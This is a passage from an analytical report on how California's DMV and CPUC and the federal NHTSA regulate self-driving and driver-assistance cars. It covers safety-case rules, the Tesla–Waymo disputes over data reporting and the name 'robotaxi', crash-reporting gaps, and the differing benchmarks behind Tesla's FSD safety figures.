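Every applicant for a testing or deployment permit must now also describe its safety case, which could matter more than the mileage requirement. The rules list 14 elements, including the intended use, operating conditions, testing process, cybersecurity and remote assistance. For remote assistance, the company must give the average and maximum communication delay between the car and the person helping it. The description must also cover "artificial intelligence safety", though the DMV names no standard for it and acknowledges that no single standard covers automated driving as a whole.

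The DMV itself reviews the safety case and can choose to consult outside experts. Before approving deployment, it must be satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Lawyers at Covington point out on their blog Inside Global Tech that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". They also note that the safety case requirement goes well beyond the voluntary self-assessments that federal regulators have encouraged for years, which tended to be high-level descriptions of the product.

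The DMV decided not to demand all of the supporting evidence, because that evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer therefore still reads the company's description of its tests, and has to know enough to ask for the tests it leaves out.

Outsiders will probably see less. The DMV says that exemptions in the state's public records law protect confidential business information, and that any experts it hires must sign confidentiality agreements. In January 2022, Waymo went to court to stop the release of its crash analyses, which it argued could give competitors "strategic insight", according to The Verge.

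The rules' bigger weakness for learned systems is how they treat software updates. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit, an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 miles of testing. They include driving on a new type of road, entering a new area and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, but not installing a retrained model. An earlier draft would have made companies file a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but the DMV dropped this after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the paperwork burdensome. If a carmaker kept to the same streets, hours and speeds, it could replace the entire network that drives the car without filing a new safety case, unless the DMV asked for one.

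### What companies can still game

Mileage is the hardest figure to fake, because the DMV receives it for each vehicle and could compare it with the odometer. But the reports don't separate miles by type of road, so a company could still lower its crash rate by adding easy miles, as Company B did.

System failures depend much more on interpretation. Suppose an end-to-end model misjudges a gap and the test driver takes over. Every sensor and computer was working, and the network produced a path as usual, but the path was bad. The rules include situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", so the DMV could argue that this was a malfunction, and a company could argue that nothing failed. Under the old definition, the takeover counted if safety required it, whether or not anything had broken. The new measure removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove the errors that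 matter most in a learned driver.

The braking trigger is harder to dispute because it relies on physical measurements. Companies can still tune a car to brake just below the threshold, which might make the ride smoother or might make the car stop too late. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian produces no braking report. The 35 mph cutoff also excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis encounter pedestrians and cyclists.

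Companies must also report which object the system perceived as the reason for braking, along with the object's distance and closing speed. This requirement suits a modular system, but the maker of an end-to-end network may have to fill in the form from an auxiliary output, which may not be what caused the braking. The form allows "no recognized object" as an answer, and a large number of those answers would be informative.

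Long stops may also fall outside the definition of an immobilisation. On a literal reading, a car that sits in a junction for 20 minutes and then drives off by itself hasn't been immobilised, because nobody has retrieved it or driven it away. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes, but the cars eventually completed their trips. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had been learning about stoppages like these from social media and the news.

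None of the reports on failures, immobilisations, braking or mileage has a field for the software version. Companies list it when they register test cars, and the DMV can ask for it after an incident. But without it in the routine reports, the DMV can't easily tell whether a new release has made the cars worse.

The DMV now has better means of checking up on companies than it had with Cruise. After a crash, it can demand camera footage, sensor data and the system's braking and steering commands, and it can suspend a permit over misleading data in any submission. The cars must also keep a read-only record of at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must preserve it for three years. But that minimum would not have settled the Cruise dispute, because the disputed footage showed what happened after the impact.

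Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. These notices are valuable because they record what someone outside the company saw. But the notice carries no set penalty, and after a traffic stop the officer leaves it in the car for the company to pass on to the DMV.

The rules also let the department limit a fleet's size, hours, area or road types, a step between a warning and a suspension. The limits can take effect immediately if the department finds an "imminent hazard". It barred Waymo from the state's freeways on that ground in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to robotaxis driving through construction zones. A deployed car that drives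 through a construction zone without crashing or getting stuck triggers none of the routine reports in the table above.

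## What do Waymo and Tesla contest before California's regulators?

The DMV decides which self-driving cars may use California's roads. A company that wants to charge passengers for rides in them also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousine firms and app-based services such as Uber and Lyft. In August 2025 the CPUC (2025) opened rulemaking R.25-08-013 to update its rules for autonomous ride services. The rulemaking also covers driver assistance.

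In Tesla's Bay Area ride service, a driver sits at the wheel and supervises FSD, the same Level 2 system that car owners use, but Tesla markets the rides under the name Robotaxi. Waymo asked the CPUC to make services like Tesla's file data regularly, get riders' consent and stop using names such as "robotaxi". Tesla opposed all three requests.

### A robotaxi with a limousine permit

Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla’s ‘Robotaxis’ Are More Like a Limo* covers a March 2026 podcast interview in which Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, explained Tesla's legal position. California treats a vehicle as autonomous only from SAE Level 3 up, and Tesla has a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company gets. Tesla therefore doesn't have to give the CPUC the trip locations, passenger numbers, mileage and stoppages that Waymo must report. Tsen described the person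 at the wheel as "a driver that is not a safety driver", though Tesla's representative, Casey Blaine, had called that person a "safety driver" at a CPUC hearing in January.

To close this gap, Waymo proposed that the CPUC require Level 2 services to file the same quarterly reports as autonomous taxis with a driver aboard. In reply comments that November, Tesla (2025) listed the contents of these reports, including trip times and locations, miles travelled, vehicle identification numbers and wheelchair access. Operators of autonomous taxis must also report the date, time, place and type of each collision. In 2024, the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* made the rules on incidents and stoppages more detailed.

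Tesla's best argument against the proposal is that the CPUC would exceed its authority over autonomous vehicles if it applied the reporting rules for those vehicles to Level 2 cars. Under California's Vehicle Code, a car with driver assistance is not an autonomous vehicle if its systems are "not capable" of driving without a human's active control or monitoring.

The word "capable" could weaken Tesla's position, though, because the statute refers to what a system can do, whereas an SAE level reflects only its intended use. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC in February that it had run an autonomous ride service in Austin since June 2025. If the Bay Area cars had the same software, a critic could argue that they were capable of driving unsupervised and that Tesla had put someone at the wheel by choice. Going by SAE level, as Tsen does, avoids that argument.

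Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge of the rulemaking, points out in *Track 1A Decision* (2026) that state law also lets the CPUC "supervise and regulate every charter-party carrier". The CPUC could therefore require Tesla to report as a limousine company, without calling its cars autonomous. Tesla accepts that limousine companies can face rules on Level 2 systems and supports requirements for driver training and safety information, but by February it wanted the CPUC to consider them outside this rulemaking.

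Tesla's practical objections are weaker. It argued that the reports would burden the CPUC with "voluminous data of little value", confuse consumers and discourage ride services from using a technology that saves lives. A quarterly filing seems unlikely to confuse consumers, especially compared with a supervised service called Robotaxi, as Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* notes. The complaint about burden is fairer because some of the fields have little to do with safety. Baker had also told the companies that he wanted useful data without unnecessary collection.

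Tesla added that the CPUC could request information about a particular trip or incident when needed, and could look up serious Level 2 crashes in the federal reports. But the CPUC has to know about an incident before it can ask about it, and the federal reports don't include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Using "seven times" as evidence

Tesla opposed the reports while using the kind of statistic they might have helped to check. In both November and February, it told the CPUC that with FSD engaged, "a driver is seven times less likely to be involved in an accident". It offered this as evidence that ride services should be free to use Level 2 systems.

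The figure comes from Tesla's own Vehicle Safety Report. The two filings give no crash count, mileage, software version or human benchmark, and "accident" could mean anything from a scraped bumper to a death. Even if the figure is right for FSD in general, it doesn't show how well the ride service performs. Tesla trains and audits its ride-service drivers, which might make them better supervisors than ordinary owners, but they spend their shifts in city traffic.

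Tesla gave one statistic about the service itself, writing that "almost 100%" of rides had engaged FSD "at some point", according to Electrek. The CPUC can't tell from this how much of the driving FSD did. If drivers used FSD for only the first mile of every five-mile ride, 100% of rides would have engaged it, but FSD would have driven 20% of the miles.

Waymo's proposal might not have filled this gap either. Every passenger mile in a driverless Waymo is automated, so total mileage is enough to calculate a crash rate. For a Level 2 service, the CPUC would need separate mileage figures for driving with FSD on and off, but Tesla's list of the required fields doesn't include that split.

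A smaller requirement would be more useful. Tesla could report each quarter how many miles its ride service drove with FSD on and how many airbag crashes it had on those miles. On city streets like those where Waymo operates, about 1.9 million miles without an airbag crash would show that the service has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. A hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each covering 150 miles a day with FSD on, would take about four months to drive that far. If the fleet's airbag-crash rate were one-seventh that of human drivers, it would have roughly a 65% chance of completing those miles without an airbag crash.

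### The power cut of December 20, 2025

Tesla's evidence against Waymo came from a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Traffic lights went out across nearly a third of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions.

Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, gave the company's account at the January 9 hearing transcribed in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the cars got through thousands of dark junctions, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Stoddard acknowledged that the delays had added to congestion and that some riders could not complete their trips. Waymo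 was changing the software to rely less on remote confirmation.

A backlog like this could form when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 workers take two minutes over each request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If 1,000 requests arrive in an hour, 400 are left waiting, and clearing them takes another 40 minutes even if no more come in. The remote team may be more than large enough on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut gives many of them the same problem at once.

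Tesla told the CPUC that its cars "were not impacted by the outage" and completed every ride. It argued that the stoppages raised questions about Waymo's reliability, and pointed to its policy of employing remote operators only in the United States. But Waymo said the problem was that it had too few remote workers for the number of requests. Tesla didn't explain how operators in the United States would have prevented that.

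Tesla's better record that day shows an advantage of having a driver in every car, since a driver doesn't have to wait for a remote worker. Blaine told the hearing that a Tesla driver could have taken over if a car had been affected. Tesla didn't specify how many rides it gave or whether FSD or the drivers took the cars through the dark junctions, so the record doesn't show that FSD handles such junctions better than Waymo's software. It is also weak evidence about crashes, because a car that stops for too long may block an ambulance without hitting anything.

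Waymo wanted more data from Tesla but was reluctant to make its own public. When Robert Mason, the judge running the hearing, asked how many cars had stopped, Stoddard replied that the number was a trade secret. Mason asked whether the number alone would be confidential if it were, for example, 75. Stoddard said it would, because a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet.

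Stoddard's reasoning isn't absurd, and Waymo had already given preliminary figures to CPUC staff and the DMV in confidence. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance answered that the public's need to know what happens in an emergency should override any trade-secret claim. He called the power cut a possible "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake. Mason noted that the CPUC had not yet ruled on Waymo's trade-secret claims. Three days later, Mason ordered companies to justify any secrecy with a detailed declaration, file a redacted public answer and give the CPUC the full version under seal (*E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling*, 2026). The count of 1,593 long stops later became public.

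In August 2026, after the power cut, the CPUC still allowed Waymo to serve more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

### Notice, consent and the word "robotaxi"

The companies agree more about what riders should know. Waymo, Uber and Tesla all support telling passengers in advance that a ride may use a Level 2 system, but they disagree about what else the CPUC should require.

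| Question | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Level 2 services follow autonomous-vehicle rules? | Yes, for quarterly reports | Wants a clear line between the two | No | No |
| Should riders have to consent before each trip? | Yes | No position in Tesla's account | No position in Tesla's account | No |
| Should the CPUC restrict names and marketing? | Yes; no "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi" | Yes, against "misleading claims" | No position in Tesla's account | No |

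These positions suit the companies' businesses. Waymo already files the reports and doesn't run a Level 2 service in California, so its proposals would burden its competitors but not itself. Some Lyft drivers have Teslas, and Lyft argued, like Tesla, that the state doesn't classify those cars as autonomous.

Waymo asked for passengers' consent before a trip in a car with a Level 2 system. Tesla argues that the driver must be free to decide when to switch the system on, and shouldn't have to ask the passenger first. That partly answers a stricter proposal than the one Tesla quotes, since Waymo didn't ask for consent each time the driver engages the system. A rider could agree once, while booking, and leave the rest to the driver. Tesla already asks customers to accept terms that mention FSD when they sign up for its app, and says a driver should respect a request for manual driving.

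Tesla raised other objections to mandatory consent, including that it could create confusion about liability or be difficult to get from a passenger with a disability or limited English. Those are reasons to design the consent screen carefully, and they also apply to Tesla's existing terms of service.

Tesla rejected restrictions on names as redundant because California already bans untrue or misleading advertising. It listed the relevant sections of the Vehicle Code, the Civil Code and the Business and Professions Code, along with a DMV regulation on statements about autonomous technology. The DMV was already bringing an enforcement action against Tesla when the company emphasized that the agency could bring one against any company that broke the vehicle-advertising rules.

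### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the DMV

In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, and with marketing that described trips needing no action from the person in the driver's seat. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the DMV delayed the suspension to give Tesla time to correct its marketing.

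Tesla initially went along with the ruling, and the DMV did not carry out the suspensions. But by March 2026, Tesla was suing the DMV to reverse the decision, insisting that both names were appropriate, according to Gizmodo. A month later it replaced the label "Autopilot" on its cars' screens with "Self-Driving".

The case supports part of Tesla's argument to the CPUC. Existing law already covered misleading names, and the threat of losing a sales licence led Tesla to change its marketing. A new CPUC rule would overlap with that law.

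But the DMV took almost three and a half years to decide the case after making its accusations, and Tesla kept selling cars under the disputed names for much of that time. If a rule listed prohibited terms, companies would know which ones they couldn't use before they launched a service. The DMV's case also concerned cars sold to consumers, so it didn't settle whether a company may call a supervised ride service Robotaxi. And a ride company that only buys Teslas has no licence to make or sell cars, so the DMV couldn't threaten it in the same way. The general advertising law would still apply, but the maximum fine Tesla cites for breaking it is only $2,500. A violation can also lead to six months in jail.

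Tesla's position is also hard to reconcile with its lawsuit. In February 2026, it told the CPUC that "comprehensive enforcement mechanisms" already protected consumers. Within weeks, it asked a court to overturn the DMV's decision, the most prominent use of those mechanisms against it. A company can believe that a law is adequate and still dispute how a regulator applied it, but the CPUC can hardly treat the DMV's decision as settling the naming question while Tesla is challenging it in court.

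The judge had to decide only whether Tesla's marketing misled buyers, not whether its cars were safe. The ruling therefore doesn't refute the "seven times" figure, and the figure would not have been a defence to a charge that the names implied a car could drive itself. The marketing could still affect safety, because a driver who believes the name may pay less attention. But measuring that effect would require data on drivers' behaviour, which an advertising case doesn't produce.

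### What the CPUC has decided so far

Baker's proposed decision of September 4, 2026, on the first set of issues in the rulemaking, deals with permits, airports and the operating conditions that companies must disclose. Level 2 ride services aren't part of that first set.

Waymo and Tesla both opposed a new requirement to tell the CPUC where and when their autonomous cars could operate, because the DMV already has that information. Tesla added that operating conditions contain trade secrets. Cities and airports wanted those conditions published. Baker proposed extending public disclosure to driverless pilot services and to full commercial services with a driver aboard. Both would have to publish a map and their hours, road types, weather limits and speed range, which anyone choosing a human benchmark needs to know. Companies could keep the underlying technical details private.

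Baker also proposed a procedure for companies whose permits have been suspended. Once the DMV restores its permit, CPUC staff could restore the CPUC permit after seeing evidence that the company has fixed the problem. San Francisco's transport agency and airport had wanted staff to have that power only for pilot services with a driver, and never after a suspension for misleading customers or the CPUC. Baker's version has no such exception, but staff could choose to refer a case to the commissioners if an important fact is still in dispute, which could cover another case like Cruise's.

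*California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the CPUC voted 5–0 in December 2026 to let robotaxi services with the right permits serve airports that agree to it. According to *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an AI-generated travel guide, Tesla was still not on the CPUC's list of autonomous-vehicle permit holders and was serving San José's airport with human drivers. Baker's proposal left the rulemaking open, but it reserved only one first-stage issue for another decision, whether children may ride alone. Any new reporting or naming rules for Level 2 services would have to come later.

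## What does the federal crash-reporting order collect, and what can it not settle?

Tesla told the CPUC that the commission could look up serious Level 2 crashes in federal records. Those records come from the Standing General Order (SGO), which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency has since amended it three times, and the order now names 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and parts suppliers.

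Before 2021, NHTSA relied heavily on quarterly reports from manufacturers. Manufacturers had to include a death only if someone had already alleged a defect, and the reports didn't identify cars with automated systems, as NHTSA explains in *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency designed the crash-reporting order to learn of crashes early enough to investigate them and find defects, not to measure how safe a system is, which explains most of the gaps in the data.

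### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers a crash if the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it. A car also counts as involved in a crash if it hit nothing but its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision.

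| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A trip to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Any vehicle needed a tow | Within 5 days | No report |
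| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the car hit another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Monthly reports are due by the 15th of the following month. Both deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which includes vehicle data, news stories and unverified complaints. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

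The order uses a 30-second window, while Tesla uses 5 seconds for its own statistics. If a driver switches FSD off and an airbag deploys in a crash 12 seconds later, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but can leave it out of its published collision rate. NHTSA wants the longer window because drivers may need time to take over and may be confused about whether the system is still on. The drawback is that the data also include crashes that the driver caused alone.

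### Two crashes on the form

In January 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin was reversing into an empty parking space at 2 mph when its right rear tyre touched the corner of a kerb. No one was injured, so Tesla didn't have to report the crash within five days. It still had to report it by February 15 if it learned about it in January, because the car had hit an object, even though the damage may well have been under $1,000. The form records the car's make and model, the type of road, the object it hit, the severity of any injury and the automation in use, and has space for a narrative. If another driver had caused the same scrape by bumping into the parked robotaxi, Tesla would not have had to report it.

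Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a crash in which a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The order requires a report within five days when someone dies in a crash and Autopilot was engaged within 30 seconds of it. Anyone reading only the engagement and severity fields would count this as a fatal Autopilot crash. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Critics can still ask whether a car should let a driver do that, but that is a separate issue from whether Autopilot steered the car into the house.

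The severity field is just as easy to misread. In July 2025, an SUV hit a robotaxi from behind as it moved forward at 2 mph in a turning lane, and the robotaxi's safety monitor later sought medical evaluation. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reports that in September 2026 another robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a rider alleged that they had sought medical care. The data list both incidents as minor injuries with hospitalisation. NHTSA deliberately accepts unverified allegations to get reports while the evidence is fresh.

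### Why the counts are not crash rates

Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its number from the SGO data, and the count had reached 17 by March 2026. Whether that is a lot depends on how far the cars drove, but companies don't have to report mileage or fleet size. NHTSA cautions in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that one company may report more crashes than another simply because it runs more vehicles over many more miles. The data therefore can't confirm or refute Tesla's published crash rates, which senators criticised in a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026).

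Comparing ADS counts with Level 2 counts is even less useful, because the reporting thresholds are very different. If the Level 2 rules had applied to Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes, the company would clearly have had to report only the one with the hospital visit. It might also have had to report two others, in which a pedicab and a motor scooter each ran into a stopped car. None of the published descriptions mentions an airbag deployment, which would also require a report.

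The national totals show the same distortion. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for ADS and 3,700 for Level 2, according to its request to renew the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Yet driverless cars are still rare, while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, reports that Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year.

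Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. Some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately, while others may hear nothing unless the owner contacts them. Consumer Reports (2026) cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned about one two weeks later from a social media post, and about the other a month later from NTSB investigators. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't set up the data feed to transmit crash information. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

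Good data links don't guarantee complete reports, though. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The agency's letter to Tesla that September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 reports with potential delays. The agency asked whether system outages or faulty communication modules in the cars had caused the delays, and whether Tesla had failed to report crashes that customers had described in claims.

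Counts from different years aren't comparable either. Until June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, however minor, and any Level 2 crash in which a vehicle needed a tow. If a hypothetical carmaker had been reporting 20 Level 2 crashes a month, six of them only because of a tow, its count would have dropped by 30% that summer without any change in its cars or drivers. The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports by different companies. NHTSA now sorts crashes in its charts by the system in use instead of the system installed, and it is still correcting old reports in which companies confused ADS with Level 2.

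### What Tesla redacts

Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative. To hide part of a narrative, a company puts brackets around the text and sends NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. The text stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow, and it refuses in advance to promise confidentiality for the rest of the form. It cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision that treated an official assurance of privacy as one reason to keep company data confidential.

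NHTSA receives the full text, so redactions don't stop it from investigating, but they make the data much less useful to everyone else. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) pointed out that companies often write "see narrative" in other fields, so redacting the narrative can hide those answers too.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only ADS operator that completely redacted its crash narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially because competitors could use the reports to judge its progress. It withdrew that claim for all 17 robotaxi crashes in the data released in May 2026.

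The narratives are mostly favourable to Tesla. In seven of the crashes, another road user ran into a robotaxi that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the robotaxi hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked tow truck. Two of those eight count as ADS crashes even though a remote operator was driving, having taken over because the car was stuck. One of these cars hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Of the remaining two crashes, one involved a dog and the other a car reversing the wrong way out of a parking aisle.

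Tesla has left the narrative public in at least some later ADS reports, including the one about the Dallas pothole. But in September 2026, Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, and the version and operating conditions in nearly all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost no narratives. Electrek also acknowledged that Tesla probably has more miles on driver assistance than any other carmaker, so a high crash count isn't necessarily a bad sign.

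The redactions matter most in the worst crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, which could have been a software fault, a driver's mistake or an obstruction ahead. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found that redactions still limited what the public could learn from the federal records.

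Tesla's argument about competitors is somewhat convincing for software versions, because a rival could use them to track how each release performs. It is much less convincing for crash narratives. The robotaxi narratives turned out to be a few sentences about speeds, lanes and kerbs, with nothing about how the software works, and a similar narrative of a Level 2 crash would probably reveal no more.

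### The 2026 renewal

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information. OMB last approved the SGO reports in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on an "extension", but by May it was requesting a "reinstatement", which suggests the old approval had lapsed. A lapse could matter legally, because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. The order itself runs until April 2028, and companies were still filing reports in the autumn of 2026.

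NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. The Virginia Department of Transportation made the best case for collecting more data. It wanted operators of commercial ADS fleets to report their miles every month by state and, where possible, by type of road. The operators already track this information, and California already requires mileage reports. Virginia didn't ask carmakers to do this for privately owned Level 2 cars, for which the data are harder to get.

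NHTSA refused to require mileage. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and said that it was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between systems. The agency can request mileage once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for some defects, such as driving into flooded roads, which a single crash can reveal. But other defects appear only as a rising crash rate. If a fleet's crashes double, NHTSA can't tell from the reports whether the software has become worse or the company has put twice as many cars on the road. Mileage would therefore improve the early warning, even if NHTSA never published a comparison.

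Virginia also objected to the exemption for minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an ADS car. It cited a 2021 study by Goodall, which found that other vehicles hit such cars from behind at five times the national rate. NHTSA replied that "fender benders" rarely help its investigations and that companies must still report the severe cases. But when a car brakes for no reason, the damage depends largely on how quickly the driver behind reacts, so the same software fault could cause an $800 scrape or send someone to the hospital. The exemption may cover fewer crashes than Virginia fears, though. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, arguing for a looser rule, said that even a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair on a car covered in sensors.

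The Alliance made the strongest case for collecting less. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the order, since the driver remains in control, and to shorten the window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation used in Europe. It also argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work. The agency assumed two hours per report and estimated an annual cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company, but companies must also review crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under the older quarterly system, manufacturers submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year.

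The Alliance's best argument was that an order that may soon cover most new cars should go through the normal rulemaking process. Its claim that NHTSA could rely on other sources for Level 2 crashes is weaker, because the quarterly reports arrive late and don't identify the automation. The Alliance also complained that the data don't account for miles travelled, but its proposed changes did not include reporting those miles.

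NHTSA kept Level 2 systems in the order, saying that the reports had informed numerous investigations. It also kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it would make new data harder to compare with old. It rejected requests for independent verification, which it said would delay reports and add to the burden. The agency itself checks for missing crashes using police reports, news stories and complaints. Virginia had suggested giving states the exact date and location of each crash so that they could match the reports against their own police records. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from sharing confidential information even with state governments.

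In May 2026, the renewal still needed a final 30-day comment period and OMB's review. NHTSA also planned to make the order a permanent regulation, which would answer the Alliance's complaint about procedure, but had not yet published a proposal.

### The Cybercab certificate

NHTSA can demand much more than a crash report when it doubts what a company has told it. In the US, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve new cars before they go on sale. Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for that certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

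In *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla to explain how it had established that the Cybercab complied with each standard, including whether it had used tests, simulations or engineering analysis, and to hand over any evidence that the car fell short. An important question is whether Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver, or met them using temporary controls that it later removed. For example, NHTSA asked whether the Cybercab's turn signals cancel when the steering wheel turns.

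The questions about standards concern equipment such as mirrors, displays and turn signals, so the answers won't show how well the software drives. But NHTSA also asked Tesla for the evidence behind its claim, which the crash-reporting order doesn't routinely require companies to submit. A Tesla officer had to sign the response under oath by September 30, and anyone who falsified or withheld information could face up to 15 years in prison.

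## Why do Tesla's safety figures differ from those of its critics?

In early 2026, Tesla reported that cars with FSD switched on travelled 5.3 million miles per major collision, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver, according to Electrek. By that measure, FSD is eight times safer. Critics who use much the same data conclude that it is two or three times safer, and some think the data can't support any figure. Most of the gap comes from the choice of human benchmark, as can be seen from Tesla's own published numbers.

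### Ten times, seven times, nine times

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, first claimed that FSD was ten times safer in July 2025, according to a May 2026 Reuters investigation republished by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. At the time, Tesla's safety report combined FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, where crashes are rarer. The edition that Hareyan covered for Torque News gave one crash per 6.36 million miles, compared with a national figure of one per 702,000.

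In November 2025 Tesla took Autopilot out of the calculation and published detailed definitions. O'Kane (2025) notes in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* that this came a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called on companies to release more data. The figure for FSD alone was around 5 million miles per major collision, about a fifth lower than the combined figure. Tesla advertised this on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page as "7x fewer major and minor collisions".

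*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a Tesla critic, puts the multiple at eight by February 2026 and nine by November. Some of the early rise occurred because Tesla's figure for US drivers dropped from 702,000 miles to 660,000. With the old figure, the February multiple would have been 7.5.

### Airbags and tow trucks

To get its US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes. That number comes from CISS, a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. About 5 million vehicles in 3.3 trillion miles is one per 660,000 miles. But FSD's major collisions are essentially airbag crashes, and cars often need a tow after milder ones, so the US average includes crashes that Tesla wouldn't count against FSD.

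Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and the ten-fold advantage fell to about three-fold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. Benedetti's figure covers FSD and Autopilot together, but if the correction is equally large for the February 2026 numbers, the eight-fold advantage falls to about 2.4-fold.

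Tesla says it chose CISS because the alternatives were worse. One federal database consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and another covers only deaths. That is a fair reason to use CISS, but it doesn't justify counting every vehicle in it, because CISS also records whether airbags deployed and Tesla could have counted only the vehicles whose airbags did. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters's questions.

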